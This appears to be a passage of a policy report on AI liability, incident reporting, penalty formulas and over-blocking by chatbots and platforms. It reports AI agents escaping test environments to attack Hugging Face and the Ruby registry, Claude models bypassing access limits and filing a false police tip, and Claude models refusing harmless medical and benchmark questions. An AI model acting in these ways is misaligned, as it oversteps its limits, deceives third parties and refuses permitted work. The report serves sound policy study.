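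The developer in Tsoy's model may still invest too little. In an invented example, ten firms each want 10 units of safety training. The developer's training is less relevant to their work, so *n* units from the developer replace only √*n* of each firm's own units, but all ten firms benefit. Every unit costs $1 million, whoever provides it. The total cost is lowest when the developer provides 25 units, which replace 5 at each firm, and each firm adds the other 5. But if the developer can recover only half of the firms' savings through higher fees, it provides 6.25 units, which replace 2.5 at each firm, and each firm adds 7.5. Providing the extra 18.75 units would save the firms $25 million, but it would cost the developer $18.75 million and bring in only $12.5 million in fees.

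Each firm reaches 10 units of safety either way, so in this example the underinvestment wastes money without making anyone less safe. It does make the public less safe when the developer's training alone takes the product beyond the firms' target, because the firms then add nothing to make up for any shortfall by the developer.

Tsoy also finds that it may not matter which firm the law makes liable. If legislators move some liability from the deployers to the developer, the developer raises its fees to cover it, and the firms' profits and the level of safety stay the same. This result holds only if the firms can pay what they owe and can bargain over both fees and safety. It would not hold for a deployer that goes bankrupt after an accident, or for a free open-weight model, whose developer has no fee to raise.

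Neither model uses data from real companies, and Tsoy's excludes catastrophic harm. Tsoy's order of events resembles the usual market, in which a business sees a finished AI model and then pays for what it uses. Laufer's fits a long-term partnership better. Laufer's description of the specialist may also be more accurate for jailbreaks, because a small app company can seldom fix a general weakness in someone else's AI model. A legislature unsure which description is right has some reason to put duties on developers as well as deployers, since that raises safety in both models.

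### What legislators have chosen

The EU holds firms strictly liable for defective products and has extended this rule to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that firms put on the market from December 9, 2026, and covers AI systems whether they run on a customer's device or in the cloud. An injured person does not have to prove that the firm was careless, but must still prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. The Directive also makes it easier to obtain evidence from the firm. It exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

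Several firms can be liable for the same injury. The maker of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component, which can include an AI model inside someone else's app. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as a manufacturer itself. The victim can claim the full amount from any liable firm, and that firm cannot reduce what it owes the victim because a third party's actions contributed to the damage. The developer of a defective model must therefore pay in full even if a criminal used a jailbreak to exploit the defect. Courts will have to decide whether being vulnerable to a sophisticated attack makes a model defective.

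The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, so it would not help Starbuck or a customer whom a chatbot misled about a discount. It also does not count information, such as the content of an e-book, as a product. A developer might therefore argue that bad medical advice from a chatbot is information rather than defective software, much as the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia did in America.

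In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to fault-based claims for some of the remaining harms. In some cases courts would have presumed that a firm's breach of duty had caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the firm proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. Victims of discrimination or defamation by AI must therefore rely mainly on national fault rules, which differ between member states.

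In 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would extend product liability in a similar way. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal claim for people harmed by an AI system, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, adds that the bill would classify AI systems as products. That would settle a question that American courts now decide case by case.

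In autumn 2026, a series of hacks by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, led to a different kind of proposal. In the most prominent incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing law may not make clear who is liable. For example, prosecutors may have to prove intent under hacking laws that Congress wrote for human hackers.

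Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes it as making companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would impose both criminal and civil liability for hacking incidents.

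*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises the two liability tests in a US senator's bill on AI agents. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. The test for developers is much closer to ordinary negligence, so the word "reckless" may be misleading about their standard. Most advanced models can now do some hacking, so nearly every case against a developer would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable.

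Separating developer from deployer makes sense when a developer sells an agent and a customer misuses it. The distinction is less useful in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI both built and ran the agents. The bill would also allow developers to be criminally punished for failing to take reasonable care, which is a severe response to a mistake. Ohm's proposal of strict civil liability for serious injuries would compensate more victims without criminal punishment.

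A week after the hearing on these hacks, Representative Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would clarify developers' liability for harm by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. Third parties matter because they never accepted the developer's terms of use or had a chance to choose a safer product. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a broader framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

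## Detecting harmful outputs and setting the size of the penalty

Whichever firm the law makes liable, it pays nothing for a harmful output that nobody discovers. The detection probability is the chance that someone discovers the harm, traces it to the firm and makes the firm pay. Suppose half the people whom a chatbot injures realise something went wrong, a tenth of those connect the injury with the chatbot, and 40 per cent of those win or settle a case. The detection probability is then only 2 per cent, because the three rates multiply.

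### Why private chats hide failures

Harmful outputs are easier to detect when they are posted publicly, because any reader can report them and researchers can collect thousands of posts, as AI Forensics did with posts that mentioned Grok. A private chat usually has one reader, and the only other record is on the company's servers. Strangers noticed the Grok images within days because people were making them in public replies on X. An image that someone made in Grok's separate app could have gone unnoticed until that person shared it.

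The only person who reads a harmful output is often unable or unwilling to report it. A man whose chatbot mistook his heart attack for indigestion may blame bad luck, or himself for not calling a doctor. A user who wanted malicious software and got it has no reason to complain, and the people whose money it steals never see the conversation. Adam Raine's parents learned what ChatGPT had told their son by searching his phone after his death. A chatbot's answers also vary, so an official who repeats a victim's question may get a good reply.

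Reading more private chats would raise the probability of detecting harmful outputs, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and many would reasonably object to a regulator reading those conversations.

### Complaints and court orders

Complaints cost a regulator little and concern real injuries, but they are a skewed sample. People are more likely to complain about severe injuries than small ones, and the number of complaints also depends partly on how easy the firm makes it to complain, as Facebook's hard-to-find complaint form in Germany showed.

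A lawsuit can give access to much more of a firm's records. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. That order ended in September, but in November the judge told OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a more senior judge upheld this in January 2026. The publishers were looking for copied articles, but a similar sample in an injury case could reveal how often a chatbot tells people with heart attack symptoms to take an antacid. A court will not normally order this until somebody has sued and shown that the logs are relevant, so lawsuits work best for detecting harms that people already suspect.

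### What firms find in their own records

Firms can search for harmful outputs on a scale no outsider can match. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes one such search, for tests in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. A misconfiguration had given the models a live connection, although their instructions described a simulation without one. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

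In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed four less serious types of behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

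Even a developer instructing its own model can leave the relevant behaviour off its list of prohibitions, as Anthropic did when it asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote in a Philadelphia police form that it recalled "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

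An AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police arrived on July 18 and went to a spam folder (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). Anthropic told the police about it 81 days later, on October 7 (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

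The police had the false statement in their files all that time, but nothing in its wording identified Anthropic or even showed that a machine had written it. The spam filter kept the harm small. If a detective had followed the tip, he or she could have wasted days of work or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and the police might still never have discovered its source. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the case, but the police depended on it to do so. The company has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

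### The duty to report serious incidents

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report certain serious incidents. The deadline is 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California, and between two and 15 days in the EU, depending on the incident. These deadlines generally run from when the firm learns of the incident, so a firm that takes months to notice one is not necessarily late. The false tip probably did not have to be reported under any of the three laws, since nobody was hurt.

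LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by a legal research institute, finds several gaps in the European duty. The Act distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5.6, from a system, which is a product built around a model. Legislators wrote their definition of a "serious incident" for systems, then reused it when they added rules for models after ChatGPT's release. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

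- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face fits this list badly. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, and "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed both add "serious cybersecurity breaches", but neither binds a court. LawAI thinks the broader reading is right, because the reporting duty exists so that regulators learn of dangers they cannot see for themselves.

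OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission's AI Office, but not an incident two months earlier, when its agents flooded the public registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the Ruby incident. A vague definition makes it easier for a firm to decide that it has nothing to report.

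The second gap is in the coverage of models that a developer keeps to itself, because the Act applies most clearly to models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released that model to the public during the incident, which gave the AI Office a firmer basis for expecting a report. If only unreleased models had been involved, OpenAI might have had no duty to report. It is also unclear whether the duty covers near misses.

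The man's delayed treatment for his heart attack is a more ordinary case. It seems to meet the definition, since permanent heart damage is serious harm to health and the model indirectly contributed to it. However, the developer can report the injury only if it hears about it.

California's definition is narrower. According to LawAI, three of its four categories apply only after harm has occurred. A developer that loses control of a model, for instance, must report it only if someone dies or is injured. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which is hard for the developer to judge. Large developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, but a developer that does less assessment has less to report. LawAI recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures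 for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. The state has already ordered its officials to propose a better definition.

### Whistleblowers and outside tests

Employees sometimes know about problems that their firm has not reported. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report catastrophic dangers, and the EU protects whistleblowers more broadly. Employees can often show what management knew, which is why the states suing OpenAI cite them. But they are less likely to know what a chatbot told a particular patient.

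Outsiders can also question the chatbots directly. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a test of seven AI services before the American midterm elections. A contractor, Dewey Digital, asked the services about the candidates and voting rules in 63 close races, using questions taken from Google's most popular autocomplete suggestions. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers.

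In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. When the researchers asked in Spanish, 32 per cent of voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English.

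Other tests have produced quite different figures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that Forum AI had asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections. The comparable figure in the October research, across all its questions, was 5.1 per cent. The chatbots may have improved in between, but the researchers also asked different questions and may have counted errors differently. A regulator who wanted to penalise errors would first have to define what counts as one.

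These tests measured wrong answers, and nobody knows how many people failed to vote because of those answers. However, the tests provide an estimate of how many failures go unseen, which complaints cannot. Suppose a million people ask about voting and 5.9 per cent of the answers could mislead them. If 590 of those 59,000 answers lead to a successful complaint, the detection probability is 1 per cent. The estimate is rough, because real users phrase their questions differently from Google's suggestions. Tests of single questions are also a poor guide to conversations that last for months, like those in the suicide cases.

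### A penalty that makes up for missed cases

If a firm pays for only a few of the injuries it causes, the law can charge it more for each one. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the standard formula in *Punitive Damages* (1998). Let *h* be the harm from one output, *q* the detection probability and *D* what the firm pays when the harm comes to light. On average, the firm pays *qD* for each harmful output. For this to equal the harm, the penalty must be

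*D = h / q*

In Shavell's earlier model, a firm that spends *x* on care has a chance *p(x)* of causing harm. With the corrected penalty of *h/q*, its expected cost is *x + p(x) · q · (h/q)*, which simplifies to *x + p(x)h*. This equals the cost to society, so the firm chooses the right amount of care even though it usually escapes liability. The victim needs only *h* in compensation. The rest can be a fine or punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish and deter.

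Suppose each harmful output costs its victims $50,000 and the detection probability is 2 per cent. The penalty should be $50,000 divided by 0.02, or $2.5 million. A firm can buy a $4 million safeguard that would prevent 100 such outputs and $5 million of harm. It should buy the safeguard, but its decision will depend on the penalty, because on average only two of the 100 outputs would be detected.

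| Penalty per detected output | Penalties the safeguard saves the firm | Cost of the safeguard | Firm's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (equal to the harm) | $100,000 | $4 million | Declines |
| $2.5 million (harm divided by detection probability) | $5 million | $4 million | Buys |
| $5 million (twice the corrected penalty) | $10 million | $4 million | Buys |

Any penalty above $2 million would persuade the firm to buy this safeguard, but a penalty of $2.5 million would also lead it to the right decision about others. If the safeguard cost $6 million, which is more than the harm it prevented, the firm would rightly decline it under a $2.5 million penalty. Under a $5 million penalty, the firm would buy it anyway.

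The calculation assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a smaller penalty can be enough, because a careful firm isn't liable for the injuries that still happen. Suppose the same firm would cause 300 harmful outputs without the safeguard and 200 with it, and courts regard the safeguard as reasonable care. By buying it, the firm avoids paying for all six outputs that would have been detected, instead of only two under strict liability, so any penalty above about $667,000 is enough.

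Polinsky and Shavell's argument can also favour lower penalties. If harm is certain to be detected, *q* is one and the firm should pay only for the harm, however angry the public is. They therefore questioned the $5 billion in punitive damages that a jury had awarded over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which was certain to be detected.

### How the maximum fines compare

The last column below shows the lowest detection probability at which each maximum would still be large enough for a $50,000 harm. It treats a euro as a dollar.

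| Law | What it penalises | Maximum fine | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Breaches of the Act's own duties, such as failing to report an incident | $1 million per violation | 5% |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Breaches of similar duties | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 5%, or 1.7% for a repeat |
| AI Act (EU), rules for general-purpose models | Breaches of the developer's duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | 0.3% or lower |
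| Florida's proposal | Crimes in which an AI product participates | No figure yet | Unknown |

California's maximum fine is well below the $2.5 million that the formula gives at a detection probability of 2 per cent. The gap is much larger for the disasters that SB 53 mainly concerns. One of the Act's thresholds is $1 billion of damage, for which the formula would give a penalty a thousand times the maximum fine even if detection were certain.

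The comparison is partly unfair, because the first three laws penalise broken duties and victims can still sue for their injuries. But the fines look small even as penalties for broken duties. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $30 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If it hides the incident and is found out, it loses the $30 million and pays the fine as well. With a $1 million fine, hiding the incident is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above about 97 per cent. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face an EU fine of $600 million, and hiding would then cost more on average than reporting once the chance of discovery passed about 5 per cent.

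In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed the much harsher approach of imposing criminal penalties on companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that the proposal targets firms with "practical control" over design, training, deployment and safety settings. They could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of their activity in the state. Reynolds's *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (2026) explains that legislators will not consider any bill until March unless someone calls a special session.

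Uthmeier was already conducting a criminal investigation into how the alleged gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, used ChatGPT before the attack. A mass shooting always comes to light, and detectives are likely to search the suspect's devices, so the formula gives little reason to charge a firm much more than its share of the harm. Uthmeier also wants to make companies liable for medical advice from chatbots. Most errors in that advice probably stay hidden, so a multiplier makes more sense there.

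The amount a company lost from a suspension would not depend on the harm it had caused. A company that earned $300 million a year in Florida would lose about $25 million from a month's suspension, whether its chatbot had done $50,000 of damage or $50 million. The court-appointed monitor may be the most useful part of the proposal for hidden harms, since a monitor with access to a firm's records could raise the probability of detecting them.

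### Why the formula is hard to use

Setting the penalty requires knowing the detection probability, which is hard to estimate because undetected cases are missing from the record. Suppose a regulator believes the probability is 2 per cent and sets the penalty at $2.5 million, when the probability is actually 0.5 per cent. The safeguard would then save the firm only $1.25 million, and the firm would decline it. If the true figure were 5 per cent, the firm would spend up to $12.5 million to prevent $5 million of harm. Outside tests can narrow the range of estimates. But the detection probability varies widely between harms, so a single multiplier for all of a firm's failures would be too high for visible injuries and too low for hidden ones.

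The harm may have no obvious price. A person who misses an election because of a chatbot has lost something valuable, but votes have no legal market price. Multiplying the penalty to account for undetected harms also multiplies any error in valuing the harm. If the probability of detection is 2 per cent, a court that overvalues an injury by $10,000 sets the penalty $500,000 too high.

American courts also limit punitive damages. They generally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, so a firm that was merely careless pays only compensation. In 1996 the Supreme Court struck down a $2 million punitive award against BMW, which had sold a repainted car as new and caused the buyer a $4,000 loss. The Court accepted that a higher ratio of punitive damages to compensation might be justified when an injury is hard to detect, but in 2003 it added that few awards of ten or more times the compensation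 would be constitutional. Four years later, it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuries to people outside the case.

In the example, the victim would receive $50,000 in compensation and the other $2.45 million would be punitive, a ratio of 49 to 1. If the ratio were limited to nine to one, the firm would pay only $500,000 in total. The safeguard would then save the firm $1 million, and the firm would decline to adopt it. A nine-to-one limit allows a full correction only when the detection probability is at least 10 per cent.

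Judges have sometimes allowed more. Later in 2003, a federal appeals court upheld punitive damages of 37 times the compensation for two motel guests whose room had bedbugs. The motel had known about the infestation and kept renting out rooms. Judge Richard Posner reasoned, much as Polinsky and Shavell had, that a wrongdoer who is caught only half the time should pay twice as much. A legislature can avoid the limits on punitive damages by setting a fine in a statute, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. Raising any penalty beyond what a firm can pay does not deter it further.

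The most serious difficulty is that firms can lower the probability of detection. Suppose the firm in the example could halve it, from 2 to 1 per cent, by deleting its chat logs sooner, at a cost of $200,000. If the penalty equalled the harm, early deletion would save only $50,000 in expected penalties, so the firm would not do it. With the corrected penalty, early deletion would save $2.5 million. The firm's total expected cost would then be $2.7 million, compared with $4 million if it bought the safeguard, so it would delete the logs and let the harm continue. The economist Arun Malik found in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) that very high fines may not be the best policy when offenders can spend money to avoid being caught.

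Courts can punish a firm for destroying evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit, but a routine policy of deleting chats after 30 days is usually lawful. Such a policy also protects users' privacy, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a firm adopted it for that reason or to avoid liability.

One response is to reduce the penalty for harmful outputs that a firm reports. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Kaplow and Shavell show that this need not weaken deterrence. In the example, a firm that hides a harmful output has a 2 per cent chance of paying $2.5 million, so it pays $50,000 on average. If the penalty for a reported output is slightly less than $50,000, the firm does better by reporting and still pays for almost all of the harm. The regulator then learns about every harmful output that the firm knows of.

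LawAI mentions a more generous version, a safe harbour like the one in aviation, which protects people from sanctions if they report incidents. That would probably lead to more reports. But if the protection covered the whole payment, a firm that reported all 100 outputs would owe the state nothing and would have little reason to spend $4 million on the safeguard unless it expected the victims to sue. Under either version, a firm can't report failures it hasn't found, and it may test less if it expects to pay for what it finds.

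## Why firms penalised only for failures block too much

Higher penalties give a firm more reason to add safeguards, but the cheapest safeguard is often to refuse the question. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss chest pain cannot mistake a heart attack for indigestion. Its developer has a reason to over-block because it pays when an answer injures someone but not when a refusal leaves someone worse off.

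### The blocking decision

Let *p* be the chance that an answer causes harm, *D* the penalty if it does, and *b* what the firm gains by answering. If the firm pays for every harm, it does best to block the answer when

*pD > b*

Society should compare the expected harm with the whole value of the answer, most of which usually goes to the user. If *h* is the harm and *v* the total value, blocking is right only when

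*ph > v*

Suppose a harmful answer causes $50,000 of harm, detection is certain, and the penalty equals the harm. Suppose also that an answer is worth one dollar in total and the firm receives one cent of that. The firm blocks the answer if the risk of harm is above 1 in 5 million, which is one cent divided by $50,000. Blocking benefits society only if the risk is above 1 in 50,000, which is the full dollar divided by $50,000. The firm therefore blocks answers with risks between these two thresholds even though society would be better off with them.

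If a million people ask a question that carries a 1 in 500,000 risk of a $50,000 injury, and the firm answers, they receive $1 million of value and two of them are injured, for a net benefit of $900,000. But the firm would earn $10,000 and pay $100,000, so it refuses. Someone who thinks the injuries matter more can put a higher price on harm, but if the penalty rises to match, both thresholds fall in the same proportion. The firm's threshold stays 100 times stricter because the firm pays for all the harm and gets a hundredth of the value.

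Ladder makers are liable for injuries too, but they keep selling ladders because the price can cover the expected claims. An AI developer could do the same if it charged for each answer according to its risk, since a user would pay an extra ten cents for an answer worth a dollar to them. But most people pay a flat subscription or nothing, so the developer collects nothing extra for a riskier answer.

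Competition reduces overblocking somewhat. If each refusal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a subscriber worth $240, the firm's real gain from answering is 25 cents, and it blocks a request only when the risk exceeds 1 in 200,000.

A low detection probability also makes the firm more willing to answer. The table returns to a gain of one cent.

| Detection probability | Penalty | Firm blocks above a risk of | Compared with society's 1 in 50,000 |
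|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50,000 | 1 in 5 million | Much too strict |
| 2% | $50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Somewhat too strict |
| 1% | $50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | Right |
| 0.1% | $50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Much too lax |
| 2% | $2.5 million | 1 in 5 million | Much too strict |

At 1 per cent, the firm ignores 99 per cent of the harm and 99 per cent of the value, so the two errors cancel out. The last row uses Polinsky and Shavell's formula, which makes the firm count all of the harm but still only 1 per cent of the value, so over-blocking returns in full.

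A better classifier (a smaller AI system that estimates the risk of a request or an answer) can reduce the loss. Suppose a million people ask about chest pain, and the answers would injure ten of them. If the firm cannot tell the questions apart, each has a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the firm refuses them all. If a new classifier picks out 10,000 questions that account for all ten injuries, the firm refuses those and answers the other 990,000, which creates $990,000 of value without injuring anyone.

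The classifier has to be very accurate, though. If it left one injury among the 990,000, the risk would be about 1 in a million, and the firm would still refuse everything. The firm also has little reason to pay for a better classifier, because it would keep only $9,900 of the $990,000.

### Hateful posts and hate crime under NetzDG

The best evidence on how platforms respond to penalties comes from Germany's NetzDG, although it fined networks for bad complaints procedures rather than for each post they failed to remove.

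Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, compared two groups of Twitter users who wrote in German. One group lived in Germany and followed the far-right party AfD. The other lived outside Germany and followed the FPÖ, a similar party in Austria. NetzDG applied only to the first group. An algorithm scored the hatefulness of more than 160,000 tweets about migration and religion, posted over three years. After the law took effect, the intensity of hate in the first group's tweets fell by 6 to 11 per cent relative to the second group's. The number of hateful tweets fell by 11 per cent, or about one per user every three months. Tweets on other topics did not change.

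This design controls for anything that affected both countries equally, such as a worldwide change in Twitter's rules, but not for national politics, and the FPÖ joined Austria's government just before NetzDG's penalties began. Andres and Slivko also collected the tweets in 2020, so they saw only those that were still online. People may have written more politely, or Twitter may have deleted the worst posts. Because the algorithm measures hostility rather than illegality, some of the missing tweets may have been lawful.

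*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) examines 811,332 tweets containing the German word for refugee. Among users whose earlier tweets had been the most toxic, toxicity fell by 19 per cent relative to other users. Among AfD followers it fell by 5 per cent. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because people selected for unusually hateful posts in one period tend to be less hateful in the next, even without the law. Selecting users by party avoids most of that problem.

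They then asked whether the law had reduced violence. Their data cover 10,080 attacks on refugees and their homes, most of them property damage. Attacks fell more in places where more people followed the AfD on Facebook. A municipality one standard deviation above the average in AfD followers had 1 per cent fewer attacks after the law than it would otherwise have had. As a check, they built a "synthetic Germany" from other countries' hate crime records, weighted to match Germany's record before the law. The comparison suggests that NetzDG prevented about 250 hate crimes a year.

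The municipal estimate assumes that places with many AfD followers and places with few would have followed the same trend without the law. They followed the same trend before the law, which supports this assumption but does not prove it. The national estimate depends on records that countries keep in very different ways. Still, the results fit a plausible explanation, which is that the law may have made attacks harder to organise. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, and social media users' attitudes to refugees did not improve.

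If the estimate of 250 is roughly right, and each harm is valued at $50,000 as above, the benefit would offset the wrongful removal of 12.5 million lawful posts a year worth a dollar each. Jiménez Durán and colleagues also estimate that the law increased the number of people using the affected platforms by about 8 per cent, which is evidence against the idea that moderation drove users away. They note that a full assessment would have to include any loss of free expression, which they could not measure.

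In interviews for *New school speech regulation as a regulatory strategy against hate speech*, however, German civil society groups said NetzDG had done little to reduce the hate people saw online. This need not contradict the statistics, because a fall of 5 or 10 per cent would be hard to notice.

### How much removed content was lawful

The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) is often cited for the claim that NetzDG caused mass over-removal. The think tank collected almost 1.3 million comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden in summer 2023, and recorded which ones disappeared within two weeks. Legal experts then assessed the deleted comments. More than half were ordinary expressions of opinion. At least 87.5 per cent were lawful in each country and on each platform, and the shares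 were highest in Germany, at 99.7 per cent on Facebook and 98.9 per cent on YouTube.

These figures show that lawful comments disappear in large numbers, but not that the law is responsible. The Future of Free Speech could not tell whether the platform, the owner of the page or the commenter had deleted a comment. Platforms also ban much lawful material, such as spam, under their own rules. An earlier study of Danish news pages on Facebook found that 98.9 per cent of removed comments were lawful, although Denmark had no equivalent of NetzDG. YouTube comments disappeared more often in Germany than in France, but Facebook comments disappeared only half as often in Germany as in France. If fear of fines explained the deletions, the pattern would probably be more consistent across the two platforms.

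*Germany's NetzDG*, an earlier assessment, concluded that the law had not led to mass requests for takedowns. None of these studies properly tests for over-blocking, which would require comparing the share of lawful content in the platforms' own removals before and after the law, with another country as a control.

### FOSTA and the personal ads

FOSTA, an American law that took effect in April 2018, comes closer to the simple model. It removed Section 230 protection from some claims about sex trafficking and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Craigslist, the classified ads site, closed its American personals section within days of the Senate's vote, before the president had signed the bill. It said it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services. The personal ads were free, so *b* was close to zero, and Craigslist lost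 almost no revenue by removing millions of people's lawful ads along with any illegal ones.

The benefits are harder to find. Trafficking victims gained a clearer route to sue websites that had knowingly profited from the crime. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal offence only once. It also found that sites had moved overseas, where investigators had more trouble getting evidence. Nobody has a reliable count of trafficking victims before and after the law, so trafficking may have fallen without anyone measuring it.

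Hacking//Hustling, a group of sex workers and their allies, surveyed 98 people who sold sex and used the internet. Around seven in ten said their income had become less stable since FOSTA, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were volunteers, and the FBI had seized Backpage, the largest site for sex ads, five days before FOSTA became law. The survey therefore shows real hardship but can't establish what caused it. Craigslist's decision is better evidence of how firms respond, because the company named the law as its reason.

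### How often AI models refuse harmless requests

Developers report very low rates of wrongful refusal. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08 per cent of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives a rate of 0.23 per cent for Opus 4.5 later that year. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, reports rates between 0 and 1.54 per cent for five recent models. But Anthropic ran these 2026 tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, and those safeguards cause most of the refusals that outsiders have measured.

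Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested four models on eight sets of medical questions in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. Claude Fable 5 refused large numbers of questions in six of the sets, while its predecessors and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused almost none of the text questions. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate the environments in which AI agents work, found similar problems, with a cybersecurity filter triggering more than 99 per cent of the refusals.

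| Test | Model | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's harmless requests, without production safeguards | Fable 5 | 0.01% |
| Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | Fable 5 | 17.4% |
| The same exam questions | GPT-5 | 0% |
| Rare disease diagnosis | Fable 5 | 99.4% |
| GlobeBench | Fable 5, then Fable 5.1 | 80%, then 41% |
| GlobeBench | Opus 5, then Opus 5.5 | 64%, then 41% |

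Fable 5 missed 258 of the exam questions, mostly by refusing, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. On the questions it did answer, Fable 5 was at least as accurate as the other models, so difficulty does not explain the refusals.

Some of the blocking looks arbitrary because it depends on details that should not affect an estimate of harm, such as the order of the options in a question. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested how Claude Opus 5.5 chose between a gamble and a certain outcome. In one task, the model refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent of the time when the certain outcome came first. Two slightly older Claude models refused none of the questions.

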